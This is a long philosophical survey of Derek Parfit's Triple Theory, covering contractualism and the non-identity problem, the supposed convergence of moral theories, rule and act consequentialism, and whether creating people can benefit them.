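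Parfit thought it would be better to drop the restriction. A woman alive today who would gain from the selfish policy could then still reject any principle that permits it, on the ground that things would go much worse. She would not need to speak for people who never exist, since she has impartial reasons of her own to care how the future goes. People born under the policy could presumably make the same objection. They could be glad to be alive and still recognise that the other policy would have been better.

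Parfit denied that this change would turn Scanlon's theory into a form of consequentialism. Outcomes are often bad because of their effects on people's well-being, and in most cases those people can appeal to these effects directly. Someone could still reject a principle that allowed them to bear a great burden so that many others could enjoy small benefits, even if there were enough of these benefits to make the outcome better. In his reply to Kirchin, Parfit wrote that people would appeal to the badness of outcomes only in "special cases" like the energy policy, and that Scanlon could keep his main claim in other cases.

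It is less clear what would limit the appeal to such cases. If anyone may reject a principle because it would make things go much worse, a football fan might object on this ground to rescuing Jones from the transmitter room. Parfit could answer that Jones's objection is stronger, or that the outcome would not really be worse if we rescued him. But he did not explain how to weigh impersonal objections against personal ones. This matters little for the selfish policy, since giving up that policy would only somewhat lower the standard of living of people alive now. It would matter much more if protecting the distant future required great sacrifices from them.

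### Wrong acts that wrong no one

*What We Owe to Each Other* closely connects acting wrongly with failing to treat someone in a way that we could justify to her. If the selfish policy is wrong only because it makes things go worse, it may wrong no one. In *Navigating Nonidentity*, Martin (2024) writes that an impersonal reading of Scanlon's contractualism "seems to amount to an entirely different theory", under which we could no longer claim that such policies wrong future people. Martin doubts that contractualists can give up the Impersonalist Restriction without giving up the ideal of justifiability to each person.

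Katz finds support in Scanlon's writings for two ways of understanding the theory. On the first, it is about which acts are wrong, whether or not they wrong anyone in particular. Scanlon's principles about promises, for instance, specify what people may and may not do, but not whom a broken promise wrongs. On the second, the theory is about what we owe to particular people, and Scanlon criticises Rawls for failing to explain why keeping a promise is something we owe to the person we made it to. On the first reading, Wilma may have acted wrongly without wronging Pebbles. Pebbles could then disapprove, as anyone might, but may have no special standing to resent what Wilma did. A similar question arises in law when children born with serious genetic disorders sue doctors for negligence without which the children would never have existed.

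This would be a serious loss if future people had a complaint of their own, but it is not obvious that Clare's child, who has a good life and dies at forty, has any grievance against her. Scanlon (2021), in *Responses to Forst, Mantel, Nagel, Olsaretti, Parfit, and Stemplowska*, makes a similar point about a pluralist answer to the problem, on which a harmful policy is wrong simply because it brings about a much worse situation. This answer does not explain our sense that such a policy wrongs future people who have bad lives. But if those people have no objection, that strongly suggests that the policy does not wrong them and that there is no wrong to them left to explain.

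A pluralist can keep Scanlon's original theory and explain in some other way why the selfish policy is wrong. Parfit could not easily do this, because the Triple Theory is supposed to cover all wrong acts. If the selfish policy is wrong but no principle that passes the three tests forbids it, the theory is false. Dropping the restriction lets Parfit avoid this counterexample, but he then has to allow a kind of reason that Scanlon deliberately excluded.

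### Objections from types of people

Scanlon sketches another answer that would keep the restriction. He suggests that the objections that matter are reasons anyone would have because they were in a certain position, rather than the objections of particular individuals. Here, people in the relevant position live with pollution, extreme heat or rising seas because of a policy, but would not have existed without it. Scanlon says it is not obvious to him that people in this position have no objection, though he admits he has no worked-out view.

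Rahul Kumar, who has developed this idea in more detail, points out that we can work out what employers and employees owe each other without knowing who any of them are. An employer who breaks the resulting rules wrongs whoever happens to be her employee. Katz illustrates the reasoning with Abraham, who drives home drunk and passes Bill on the road without hitting him. We can justify a rule against drunk driving by comparing the inconvenience to drivers with the danger to other people on the road. When Abraham breaks this rule, he wrongs Bill, because Bill is one of those people. Similarly, a rule might require parents to take easy precautions for their future children. Wilma breaks this rule, and Pebbles is her future child, so Wilma seems to wrong Pebbles.

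Katz accepts that this shows how Wilma's act can be wrong but doubts that it shows Wilma wrongs Pebbles. Bill would have been safer if Abraham had obeyed the rule, but Pebbles would never have existed if Wilma had obeyed hers. When Pebbles asks whether Wilma can justify her conduct to her, Pebbles can reasonably consider her own existence and the people and music she loves.

Martin distinguishes two ways of understanding Kumar's proposal. On one, the type "future person" itself has a reason to object. But a reason is always a reason for some person, and a theory based on the reasons of types would not be about what we owe to people. Martin quotes a passage from *On What Matters* in which Parfit described such a "general person" as "a vast group of possible individuals", only one of whom will be actual.

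A particular person might object that the policy is worse for people of her type. Martin replies that she cannot make this objection on her own behalf, because she would be complaining of something that has not happened to her. Suppose we must choose between two treatments for a painful disease. Treatment A works better than Treatment B but costs more, and because of medical differences between patients, no one can receive both. "Future patients" will do worse if we choose B, but a woman who can be helped only by B has a strong reason to want us to choose it. If we think of her only as a future patient, we ignore the fact that matters most to her. Martin thinks we make the same mistake when we describe someone as a future person and leave out that she would not exist without the policy.

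Kumar might appeal to our ignorance of who these people will be. If we don't know which treatment a patient could receive, for all we know she could end up in either programme, and choosing B exposes her to a greater risk of getting the less effective treatment. Martin agrees that she could object to this risk. But we know that each future person could exist under only one of the energy policies, so the choice doesn't expose any of them to a risk of living in the worse world instead of the better one.

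### Whether Pebbles could reject her own existence

Other contractualists focus on what an actual future person could say on her own behalf. In *What We Owe to Future People*, Finneron-Burns (2015) argues that Scanlon's theory can include future people and avoid the Non-Identity Problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Finneron-Burns's later work does not rely on types. On this view, we owe justification to people who will actually exist, as we do to people who exist now, but not to merely possible people.

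This would help only if Pebbles could reasonably reject a principle that led to her own existence. Finneron-Burns thinks this is plausible, because even if existing is good for her, that good need not outweigh every burden that comes with it. Katz replies that Pebbles would have to consider the reasons on both sides. He adapts a case of Parfit's in which a surgeon operates on an unconscious patient without her consent, damaging her intestines but saving her life. The patient has serious reasons to object, but most people think the surgeon does not wrong her, because saving her life was more important. Similarly, Pebbles may have a reason to object to what Wilma did but not be able to reasonably reject it.

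Rivka Weinberg argues that Pebbles should leave her existence out of the comparison, because nobody lacks anything by never existing. Pebbles's blindness would then count against Wilma's act, even though her enjoyment of music would not count in its favour. Katz finds this arbitrary, since Wilma is responsible for the blindness only by causing Pebbles to exist, which also makes her responsible for the good things in Pebbles's life. He thinks Pebbles could reasonably judge the act justified or unjustified, and that contractualism does not settle which judgment is right.

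Martin suggests that contractualists might do better with objections that don't compare what happens with what would otherwise have happened. A person might object, for example, that her life falls below some acceptable standard. This could explain what is wrong with policies that leave future people in misery, even if their lives are still worth living. It would not explain why Clare should wait, because Sarah's child could make any objection to a life of forty years that Clare's child could make. It also would not cover an energy policy that replaced people who would have had wonderful lives with others whose lives were merely good, because those lives would still be above the standard.

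## Whether the three theories become one

Scanlon's original Formula conflicts with the other two conditions about Jack's treatment and the selfish energy policy. Parfit revised it to remove these conflicts, letting people object on behalf of a group and object that things would go much worse. He believed that after these changes the three conditions pick out the same principles.

### How the conditions come to agree

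In his Kantian argument, Parfit concluded that the optimific principles are the only ones that everyone could rationally will. He then argued that these are very likely also the principles that no one could reasonably reject, as Baumann explains in *In Search of the Trinity* (2021).

In Lifeboat, White could rationally choose the principle of saving the greater number even though she will die, but every alternative is one that someone could not rationally choose. Under the Individualist Restriction, her objection to that principle is still as strong as anyone's objection to the alternatives, because she loses as much by dying as anyone else does. Hooker therefore points out that Scanlon's theory must allow some adding up of burdens to agree with the other two.

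A person could still rationally accept a principle that she could also reasonably reject. A woman might have sufficient reason to give up a vital organ to save a stranger, and yet reasonably reject a principle that required her to. Parfit could reply that such a principle would not be optimific, because life under it would be too frightening. This reply keeps the conditions in agreement only if the fear and disruption outweigh the lives saved.

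### Why Parfit wanted agreement

Parfit thought that some moral claims are true, and that if none were, nothing would matter. He considered deep moral disagreement among thoughtful people one of the strongest reasons to doubt that there are moral truths. It is harder to dismiss what Parfit called an epistemic peer, someone who has the same evidence and whose judgment has been just as reliable, than an opponent who is biased or misinformed. If we have no reason to think we are more likely to be right than our peers, he wrote, "we could not rationally keep these beliefs".

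Kantians, contractualists and consequentialists seemed to disagree about the nature of morality. Near the end of the first volume of *On What Matters*, Parfit argued that they "are climbing the same mountain on different sides". In his view, they start with very different theories but arrive at the same one by revising them to answer objections.

Chappell doubts that agreement would help much. Even if every living philosopher accepted the Triple Theory, there would still be coherent moral views that nobody held, and we could not refute them without assuming something their defenders would deny. The same is true of the view that the world began five minutes ago. Chappell thinks disagreement should worry us when it reveals a mistake by our own standards, but not when it only shows that someone has different starting points. Parfit might have answered that a peer's disagreement, unlike a merely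 possible opponent's, is itself some evidence of a mistake. But act consequentialists and virtue ethicists are also peers, and, as Chappell notes, their theories seem to remain separate from the Triple Theory.

The agreement may also be less significant because Parfit had to revise the theories to get it. McNaughton and Rawling write, "Of course they agree if they've been modified to do so." Hooker, who is much more sympathetic to the project, is not surprised by the agreement for a similar reason. He argues that if we choose the version of each theory that best fits our moral intuitions, those versions will naturally have similar implications.

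Parfit defended his revisions by arguing that the theories needed them anyway. Many Kantians had regretfully concluded that the Formula of Universal Law could not be made to work, and he thought that his two changes made it work. He denied that his changes to Scanlon's theory abandoned familiar moral ideas, since most people already believe that it matters how many people bear a burden. This reply is fair, because the white hotel owner is a problem for Kant's formula, and Case Two is a problem for Scanlon's, whether or not anyone wants the formulas to agree with rule consequentialism. But Parfit chose all the repairs himself, and other repairs might have made the theories diverge.

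### What each condition adds

According to Shibasaki's *D. Parfit on Unified Theory, Triple Theory and Objectivism* (2024), Parfit held that a principle that meets one of the three conditions necessarily meets the other two. If that is true, removing any two of the conditions would not change which acts the theory condemns.

The conditions might still differ in what they explain. In his 2017 replies, Parfit points out, while discussing something else, that the descriptions "the only even prime number" and "the positive square root of 4" both apply to 2 and could not apply to anything else. Yet being the only even prime number is not the same as being the positive square root of 4. Similarly, being optimific is not the same as being a principle that everyone could rationally will, even if the same principles always have both features.

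Parfit thought that the Kantian feature was fundamental. In a passage that Chappell quotes, he wrote that what is fundamental is the belief that we ought to follow the principles that everyone could rationally will, "not a belief about what ultimately matters". He therefore called his view "only one-third Consequentialist". He and a rule consequentialist would both tell us to follow the optimific principles, but Parfit's reason would be that everyone could rationally will them, rather than that their acceptance makes things go best.

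Parfit's higher-level wrong-making property is also supposed to unite the more particular facts that make acts wrong. McNaughton and Rawling doubt that any such property exists. They ask why benevolence, fairness and respect for people's choices should share anything deeper than the fact that they all matter morally. In their view, moral thinking consists in weighing particular reasons, and a procedure for selecting principles only complicates it.

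### Three theories or one

Baumann thinks Parfit never made clear how many theories he ended up with. Parfit's image of climbers on one mountain suggests three, since the climbers arrive by different routes and may still disagree about why their conclusions are correct. But the Triple Theory, which appears at around the same point in the book, is a single theory. Baumann argues that Parfit fails to get what he wanted on either reading.

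Suppose first that three theories remain, agreeing about which acts are wrong but not about why. Science has had similar cases. In the sixteenth century, both the Ptolemaic and the Copernican systems could account for the observed motions of the planets, though they disagreed about what moved around what. Baumann adapts an argument that philosophers of science have used about such cases:

1. If two moral theories account for exactly the same evidence, it is equally reasonable to believe either.
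2. If so, we have no reason to call one of them true and not the other.
3. If they contradict each other, they cannot both be true.
4. If they cannot both be true and we have no reason to favour either, we should not consider either of them true.
5. Even our best moral theories have rivals of this kind.
6. So we should not consider even our best moral theories true.

Many realists would reject the second or fourth premise. Parfit can hardly do so, given what he says about disagreeing with peers. He could say that one theory is simpler or otherwise more believable than its rivals, but then we should accept only that theory. Making the theories agree also removes a way of choosing between them, because no imagined case could count against one without counting against all three. Scientific realists usually hope that rival theories will predict different results, because an experiment can decide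 between them only if they do.

Parfit might have replied that agreement about which acts are wrong is enough. He thought only that in ideal conditions there would be no "deep and widespread moral disagreements", which allows some disagreement to remain. Baumann answers that disagreements about what makes acts wrong are among the deepest. He also asks why we should trust our verdicts if we cannot explain them. This second objection seems too strong, since sixteenth-century astronomers could trust a prediction both systems made without knowing which system was true. But disagreements about the nature of morality would remain on this reading, and Parfit had named them among his main reasons for concern.

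If only one theory remains, there is no longer a choice to make, but Baumann thinks that the reconciliation is lost too. In his view, a consequentialist is someone who explains right and wrong by appealing to outcomes, so a theory that rejects this explanation isn't even partly consequentialist. If the theory's explanation is Kantian, contractualists must give up theirs as well. Parfit would then be telling most of his peers that they were wrong about what makes acts wrong, much as any philosopher with a new theory does.

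Baumann considers whether each condition could partly explain why an act is wrong. He objects that the three explanations are rivals, each meant to be complete. When a consequentialist offers an explanation, a Kantian does not usually reply that it is correct but incomplete. Charles Larmore, whom Baumann quotes, compared the Triple Theory to the Trinity, in which one of the three has priority over the others. Larmore thought the Kantian part had priority and Scanlon thought the contractualist part did, while Barbara Herman found the theory strongly consequentialist.

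Parfit died before Baumann's paper appeared, but the Kantian argument suggests a partial answer. White could rationally will the principle of saving the greater number mainly because of the lives it would save. Good outcomes therefore help to explain why everyone could will the principle, which explains why it is wrong to break it. On this answer, outcomes are part of the explanation, as consequentialists claim, but not all of it. The answer gives less support to contractualists of Scanlon's kind, because reasonable rejection plays no part in it.

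### Consent, rights and runaway trains

In their comments in the second volume of *On What Matters*, Susan Wolf and Allen Wood objected that Parfit had left out much of what matters in Kant, and Simon Kirchin later took up their objections. Wolf complained that Parfit asks what people could rationally consent to and neglects whether they actually consent. Parfit replied that many acts are wrong because people do not consent to them, even if they could rationally have consented. To cover such acts, he suggested a Rights Principle, under which everyone has a right not to be treated in certain ways without their actual consent.

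The Triple Theory may not satisfy a Kantian. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, treating people as ends is usually taken to mean respecting their rights even when violating them would do more good. The essay's objection is that Parfit treats rights mainly as a means of promoting people's well-being and distributing it properly. The Rights Principle does not remove this worry, because under the Triple Theory it would also have to pass the three tests.

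McNaughton and Rawling illustrate the problem with a world of extremely cruel people. Those who believe in a constraint against killing the innocent think it holds wherever there are people who can act morally. But if teaching the cruel people to give up gladiatorial contests were too great a burden, the rules with the best results might permit the contests. Parfit answered a similar objection, from a chapter by the same two philosophers, by saying that he was arguing about how the Kantian formula relates to rule consequentialism and could leave open which constraints they support. This is a good defence of the claim that the theories agree, but it does not help much in deciding whether the principles they agree on are correct.

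Wood also objected to Parfit's method, calling cases like Tunnel and Bridge "worse than useless for moral philosophy", partly because they leave out people's rights and entitlements. The essay in The New York Review of Books gives an example in which the person who would die in Tunnel is a ten-year-old, and the five we could save are child-killers who tied him to the track. Most people would no longer decide by counting lives. Parfit replied that most philosophers who use such cases do so to argue against consequentialism. Philippa Foot, for instance, used them to defend the distinction between killing people and failing to save them.

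Parfit also noticed that Kirchin partly endorsed two conflicting objections. Wolf thought that Parfit should have relied on intuitions about particular cases instead of general principles, and Wood thought the reverse. Parfit believed that we need both. Kirchin also complained that the Triple Theory left out a particular Kantian view, and Parfit answered that he had never meant to include every Kantian view. The Kantian part of the theory concerns only the Formula of Universal Law, so a Kantian view that starts from the dignity of persons may not be among those that Parfit says converge.

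### When breaking the best rule would do more good

Suppose the optimific rules forbid breaking promises for small gains. A man has promised to help a friend move house, but learns that he could do slightly more good that afternoon by helping someone else. He knows that breaking his promise would have no further bad effects. An act consequentialist will ask why he should keep it. The rule is a good one because its acceptance usually makes things go better, but following it on this occasion would make things go slightly worse.

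Parfit took this challenge seriously. Chappell reports that he found it "very plausible" that all that ultimately matters is how well things go, and accepted that, if so, it plausibly could not be wrong to do what we know would make things go best. That is why he thought rule consequentialism needed a Kantian foundation. On this foundation, the man should keep his promise because everyone could rationally will a principle that requires him to, and this reason still holds when breaking the promise would do more good. Hooker has defended rule consequentialism similarly, suggesting that a rule consequentialist's basic moral motive could be to act in ways that are impartially defensible, not to produce as much good as possible.

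Chappell points out that Parfit never explicitly rejected the claim that only outcomes ultimately matter. He therefore reads Parfit as concluding only that people who reject that claim and are drawn to Kant or Scanlon should accept the Triple Theory. This fits Parfit's remark that he had not claimed that we ought to accept the theory. On this reading, someone can accept the whole argument and remain an act consequentialist.

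The challenge would be weaker if the best rules contained exceptions for cases in which following them does no good. Douglas Portmore imagines a coming climate disaster that people could prevent if nearly everyone made large sacrifices, but no one will make them. Rule consequentialism seems to require each person to make a pointless sacrifice. Parfit replied that the best rules could require us to do our part unless others are not doing theirs, in which case we should do whatever would make things go best given how they are acting.

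This reply leads to another difficulty. A rule might tell us to do our part unless some other people are not doing theirs, and in that case to do whatever we like. If we judge rules only by what would happen if everyone followed them, this rule is as good as Parfit's, though in the real world it would permit almost anything. Parfit concluded that rule consequentialists should also ask what would happen if only some people followed or accepted a rule. The man with the promise may still have to keep it, because a rule that let people break promises whenever they expected to do slightly more good might weaken trust.

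### What the third volume conceded

In the third volume of *On What Matters*, Parfit discusses act consequentialism at greater length than any other moral theory. According to *Parfit on Act Consequentialism*, which draws on correspondence with him, he had always been more open to the theory than readers of the first two volumes assumed. In the third volume, he tried to bring it closer to ordinary moral beliefs.

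He did this by developing what he called act-involving act consequentialism, which counts the moral value or badness of acts themselves as part of the outcome. Hooker explains that if breaking a promise is bad in itself, this badness may outweigh a slight gain in well-being, so the man should help his friend after all. An act can be bad in itself without being wrong, as a lie that saves many lives may be. The resulting theory resembles David Ross's, in which we have several basic duties that can outweigh one another.

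The theory still departs from ordinary morality about the special duties each of us has. Suppose a mother can help her own child only by leaving other parents unable to help theirs. If parents' helping their children is good in itself, the theory requires her to promote as much of it as she can, which may mean neglecting her own child. Hooker thinks many of us would say she should help her own. He adds that the theory needs a long list of separate assumptions about which kinds of act are good or bad. Rule consequentialism can support similar verdicts with a single principle, so it explains more.

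Parfit also suggested that impartial rationality might be a rival to morality from outside, as egoism is. An act could then be wrong even though we had strong impartial reasons to do it. *Parfit on Act Consequentialism* argues against this suggestion. The suggestion would let Parfit keep his claim that breaking the best rules is wrong, but he would have to admit that we might sometimes have sufficient reason to do wrong for the sake of a better outcome.

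Parfit still preferred rule consequentialism. One of his arguments starts from the premise that what matters most is how well things go, which an act consequentialist would accept. He then claims that things would go best if we had the best motives and tried to follow the best rules, and concludes that we ought to do so. These motives include strong love for particular people.

Chappell finds this puzzling, because Parfit had argued in *Reasons and Persons* that a moral theory can be true even if it would be better for people not to believe it. Hooker also objects that things might go best in a mixed population, with some act consequentialists and some people who follow ordinary rules. Parfit dismissed this possibility because he thought moral truths are the same for everyone, so everyone ought to have the same moral beliefs. But the argument was about which beliefs have the best effects,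 and a mixture of beliefs might have better effects than everyone believing the truth.

His argument from tiny harms is more promising. Millions of people contribute to global warming, but no one person's contribution perceptibly affects anyone. Parfit thought rule consequentialism best explains why such acts are wrong, because it is about what people do together. Chappell replies that an act consequentialist can explain this too. If all the contributions together do more harm than good, the average contribution must as well, however thinly the harm is spread.

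Finally, Parfit argues that rule consequentialism fits what Sidgwick called Common Sense Morality, which includes a general duty to do good, prohibitions on harming, stealing and lying, special duties to family and friends, and some freedom to favour oneself. Parfit suggested that the best principles of Common Sense Morality may also be the optimific ones, in which case each theory would support the other. Hooker concludes that Parfit should have proposed a Quadruple Theory that includes Common Sense Morality, and thinks that a good version of virtue ethics might make it a Quintuple Theory. However, Common Sense Morality as Hooker understands it leaves open whether any deeper principle justifies its rules. It therefore offers no rival explanation of why those rules are correct, and can join the other theories only because its rules match theirs.

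## Whether being brought into existence can benefit someone

Once Parfit let people reject a principle because its acceptance would make things go much worse, all three conditions of the Triple Theory depended partly on which outcomes are better. The theory can then condemn the selfish energy policy only if that policy makes things go worse despite being worse for no one. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit had explained how a policy could do this, using a principle he called Q. Q implies that if the same number of people would exist in either of two outcomes, the outcome in which people would have a lower quality of life is worse.

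Q gives the answers most people expect about the energy policy, and about Clare, who could have conceived a longer-lived child by waiting. But it does not apply when the number of people differs between outcomes, and Parfit admitted that it would have to follow from some wider theory. It is also impersonal, meaning that it does not appeal to what would be better or worse for particular people. Many philosophers rejected it because they think the part of morality concerned with well-being is about how our acts affect people.

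By 2017, Parfit thought relying on impersonal principles had been "a bad mistake". He still accepted Q's implications, but now thought he could explain them by what is good for people. In a talk presenting an earlier version of this argument, he said he wanted to "undo some of the damage" he had done when he first wrote about the Non-Identity Problem.

### "Worse for" and "less good for"

The new explanation uses a distinction that McMahan (2013) draws in *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives*. Existing cannot be better for someone than never existing, because never existing would then have been worse for her, and there would have been nobody for it to be worse for. But existing can be good for her, if the good things in her life outweigh the bad. McMahan calls this good an existential benefit. A person whose life is bad for her suffers an existential harm.

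Parfit then compared three kinds of principle about outcomes:

- **The Strong Narrow Principle:** an outcome cannot be worse than another if it would be worse for no one. (This is the Narrow Telic Principle that Clare's case challenges.)
- **The Weak Narrow Principle:** an outcome is in one way worse if it would be worse for people.
- **The Wide Principle:** an outcome is in one way worse if it would be less good for people, because it would benefit them less than the other outcome would have benefited people.

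The Weak Narrow Principle and the Wide Principle agree when the same people would exist in both outcomes. If Ruth refuses the treatment that would let her child live to eighty, the result is both worse and less good for her child. The principles can disagree when different people would exist. The energy policy is not worse for anyone born under it, and may even be good for them. On the Wide Principle, its outcome is still worse, because the policy is much less good for them than the better policy would have been for the people who would have lived instead.

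In Parfit's most extreme example, we discover how to live for a thousand years, but in a way that leaves us unable to have children. Everyone chooses the longer life, and human history ends when we die. The Strong Narrow Principle implies that this would be no worse than the survival of humanity, since no future people would exist for whom it was worse. Parfit thought it would probably be very much worse, because our long lives would be much less good for us than humanity's survival would be for a vast number of future people.

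Under the Wide Principle, we can consider each outcome separately and ask how good it would be for whoever lives in it, so it makes no difference who those people are. Masny (2020) explains in *On Parfit's Wide Dual Person-Affecting Principle* that an outcome in which Ann exists at level 50 and Beth never exists is exactly as good as one in which Beth exists at level 50 and Ann never does.

### Whether every benefit is a comparison

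Many people deny that our parents benefited us by causing us to exist. Parfit stated their argument in three steps:

1. An outcome benefits us only if the alternative would have been worse for us.
2. Never existing could not have been worse for us, because there would have been no "us".
3. So coming into existence did not benefit us.

Parfit rejected the first step. He agreed that most things that benefit us are better for us than the alternative, but denied that their goodness consists in this comparison. The goodness of a sporting team does consist in a comparison, since we cannot tell how good a team is without knowing how it does against others. But while having friends is better than having none, it is good because of what friendship is like. A life can similarly be good for someone because of what it contains. In his talk, Parfit pointed out that when we ask whether our life is worth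 living, we ask whether the good things in it are worth putting up with the bad, and we can answer this without comparing our life with never existing.

Someone might still insist that the word "benefit" implies a comparison. Parfit could give up the word and say only that some lives are good for the people who live them. The important question is whether such lives make an outcome better.

In Parfit's Case One, either Sam will exist and have fifty years of suffering, or he will never exist. It would clearly be worse if Sam existed. But if all harms were comparative, we could not explain this by saying that existing would be worse for Sam, because if he had never existed, there would have been no Sam for whom that was better. Parfit instead explains it by saying that Sam's life would be bad for him, and that never existing would not be bad for him. If Sam already existed, filling his life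 with suffering would be bad for him, and the suffering would be no less bad for him if we caused it by creating him.

Some philosophers accept this about Sam but deny that a happy person can benefit from being created. Parfit argued that this combination cannot be right. He found it fairly plausible that harms and benefits are both comparative, and more plausible that both are intrinsic, but he saw no good reason to treat suffering one way and happiness the other. At most, our reasons not to harm people may be stronger than our reasons to benefit them, which is a difference of degree.

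This argument is convincing about what is good or bad for the people themselves. It does not yet show that adding people whose lives are good for them makes an outcome better. One could agree that a happy woman's life is good for her and still doubt that the world would have been in any way worse without her.

### Making people happy and making happy people

The philosopher Jan Narveson expressed this doubt in 1973, when he wrote that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people" (quoted in Temkin 2014, *Rethinking the Good*). Most people who agree also think that we have strong reason not to create people like Sam. Philosophers call this pair of beliefs the Asymmetry. Parfit replied that nobody could plausibly be neutral about making miserable people, which is just as bad as making people miserable.

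A defender of the Asymmetry can answer that creating a miserable person gives someone grounds to complain, while failing to create a happy person does not. Pummer imagines a button that would create Eve, who would have sixty years of happiness, and another that would create Zeke, who would have sixty years of suffering. Zeke could object if we created him, but no one could object if we did not create Eve. Parfit had once suggested a similar explanation, which assumed that an act can be wrong only if it is bad for someone who ever lives. In *A Reply to Sterba* (1987), he pointed out that he had not endorsed this explanation, because no one who accepts that assumption can solve the Non-Identity Problem. In 2017 he added that although Eve could not complain if we failed to create her, she would have reason to be grateful if we created her.

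Pummer's own view gives this gratitude a limited role. The suffering in a possible life gives us a reason that can require us not to create it, while the happiness gives us a reason that can only permit us to create it. Suppose Amy would have sixty years of happiness and six months of suffering. Her suffering counts against creating her, but her happiness can make it permissible. Pummer can also explain why it may be wrong to choose a policy under which future people would suffer more, even if their lives would be worth living. It is harder for him to explain why Clare should wait. A child who lives to eighty may well suffer more in total than one who dies at forty, and the extra forty years of happiness would permit Clare to wait but not require her to.

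Parfit could accept much of what Pummer says about Eve, because Pummer discusses which acts are wrong and makes no claim about which outcomes are better. It might be better if Eve existed even though nobody has to create her.

McMahan gives a further argument against complete neutrality. All lives contain some suffering, so if the good things in a life could not make up for it, having children would nearly always be wrong unless other people benefited enough. The philosopher David Benatar accepts this conclusion. McMahan asks us to imagine that we can give birth control to only one of two couples. One couple's child would live for two years in unremitting pain. The other's would have more than eighty happy years but suffer slightly more in total. If only suffering counts, we should prevent the happy life, which is very hard to believe.

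It follows that the good in a life can at least cancel out the bad, which McMahan calls its canceling weight. He thinks the good also has reason-giving weight, meaning that it can give us a reason to create someone. Suppose we could create a person who would live to eighty, create a different person who would live to sixty, or create no one. Most people think we have no reason to create either person, but that if we do create someone, it should be the one who would live longer. McMahan finds this puzzling, because we could decide to create someone on a whim, and it is unclear how a whim could give us a reason to prefer the longer life. He compares the choice to picking apples, where we would have no reason to pick better ones if we had no reason to pick any.

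Some reasons do depend on our decisions. I may have no reason to make a promise, but once I make it I have a reason to keep it. But a promise gives someone a claim on me, and neither possible person has a claim to exist. Defenders of neutrality therefore still need to answer McMahan's argument, though it does not prove that happy lives make outcomes better.

A narrow theory can preserve the Asymmetry if it has another way to deal with Clare's case. In *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, Meacham proposes that we find each person's highest level of well-being across the available outcomes, counting non-existence as zero. The harm we do is the total amount by which the people who exist fall below their highest levels, and we should do as little harm as possible. Creating Sam would do great harm, because his well-being would be far below zero. Failing to create Eve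 would do her no harm, because only the shortfalls of people who exist are counted.

Taken alone, this theory permits Clare to conceive at once, since her child could not have had a better life. Meacham therefore pairs people across different outcomes, treating the two children Clare might have as if they were, for moral purposes, the same child, who could have lived to eighty. This gives the right answer about Clare, but only by comparing her child's life with the life of someone who is, in the ordinary sense, another person. The Wide Principle gives the same answer without this pairing.

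### Three cases against the Weak Narrow Principle

Parfit used simple cases to argue against the Weak Narrow Principle. He assumed that each extra year of life is an equal benefit and that the people do not differ in any other relevant way. In the tables below, the numbers are the ages at which people would die, and a dash means that someone would never exist.

| **Case Two** | Tom | Dick | Harry |
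|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 80 | – |
| B | 80 | – | 60 |
| C | – | 60 | 80 |

The Weak Narrow Principle implies that A is worse than B, because Tom would live twenty years longer in B and B would be worse for no one. Dick would not exist in B, but that would not be worse for him. For the same reasons, B is worse than C, in which Harry would live twenty years longer, and C is worse than A, in which Dick would live twenty years longer. Each outcome is therefore worse than one of the others.

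In his talk, Parfit compared this to claiming that gold weighs more than silver, silver more than copper, and copper more than gold. If "better" worked this way, we could make a series of changes, each for the better, and end up with a worse world than we started with. On the Wide Principle, the three outcomes are equally good, since in each one person lives to eighty and another to sixty.

| **Case Three** | Mary | Kate | Ruth | Jill | Total years |
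|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 70 | 50 | – | – | 120 |
| E | – | 60 | 25 | – | 85 |
| F | – | – | 30 | 10 | 40 |

Kate would live longer in E than in D, and Ruth would live longer in F than in E. The Weak Narrow Principle therefore implies that D is worse than E and that E is worse than F. If "worse than" is transitive, D is also worse than F, which means that two lives totalling 120 years would be worse than two lives totalling forty. A defender of the principle could avoid this conclusion by denying that "worse than" is transitive, but she would still have to say that D is worse than E, although E replaces Mary's seventy years with Ruth's twenty-five and gives Kate only ten more years.

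| **Case Four** | Tom | Dick | Harry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 years of pain | – | 1 day of pain |
| B | – | 1 day of pain | 2 days of pain |

Here the principle implies that B is worse than A because Harry would have one more day of pain in B, even though Tom would have more than eighteen thousand days of pain in A. Tom's pain is not counted because he would not exist in B.

Parfit thought Cases Three and Four were decisive. They are decisive against anyone who accepts only the Weak Narrow Principle. But that principle is only about what makes an outcome worse "in one way". Someone could agree that D is worse than E in one way, because Kate would die sooner, and still think that D is better overall, because Mary's life would be so much longer than Ruth's. The cases therefore do not refute a view that combines the two principles.

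### Giving existential benefits less weight

On the Two-Tier View, existential benefits make outcomes better, but they count for less than ordinary benefits, which people receive when they would otherwise have been worse off. Suppose that existential benefits have half the weight. In Case Three, Mary's seventy years exceed Ruth's twenty-five by forty-five. At half weight, this difference is still more than twice Kate's ten years, so the Two-Tier View correctly ranks D above E. McMahan, who suggests a view of this kind, would discount existential harms much less than existential benefits, or not at all, so the view can also give the right answer in Case Four.

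Case Two is a more serious problem. Tom would live twenty years longer in B than in A, and these years count in full. The person who would exist with him would live to sixty instead of eighty, but this loss of twenty years counts as only ten, so B is better than A. By the same calculation, C is better than B, and A is better than C. Any discount, however small, will produce this circle, because the three outcomes are otherwise exactly equal.

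McMahan's case for a discount begins with an existing person who will die at sixty unless we help. We could enable him to live to eighty, or we could use our resources to ensure that the next person born is someone who will live to eighty rather than someone else who would live to sixty. Most people think we should help the existing person, and McMahan suspects that many would agree even if our help would let him live only to seventy.

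Parfit also asks what people could truthfully think afterwards. If we don't help someone we could have helped, he may have the "bitter thought" that he will die twenty years early, although helping him would have been worse for nobody. If we do help him, the person who lives to sixty has no such thought, because he owes his existence to our choice.

Parfit's best evidence on the other side is an example from *Reasons and Persons*. A government must cancel one of two medical programmes. Pregnancy Testing would prevent a disability in a thousand children already conceived. Preconception Testing would lead couples to delay conception, so that a thousand children without the disability would be born instead of a thousand different children with it. Many people think it makes no difference which programme the government cancels. McMahan notes that if Pregnancy Testing could prevent only 999 disabilities,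 it would seem better to cancel it, though this would be worse for 999 children.

These intuitions are hard to reconcile. If it makes no difference whether we help a future person or ensure that a longer-lived person exists instead, and no difference whether we help a future person or an existing one, then we should also be indifferent between helping an existing person and ensuring that a longer-lived person exists, but few of us are. McMahan is inclined to give up the claim that the two medical programmes are equally important.

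### When another outcome becomes possible

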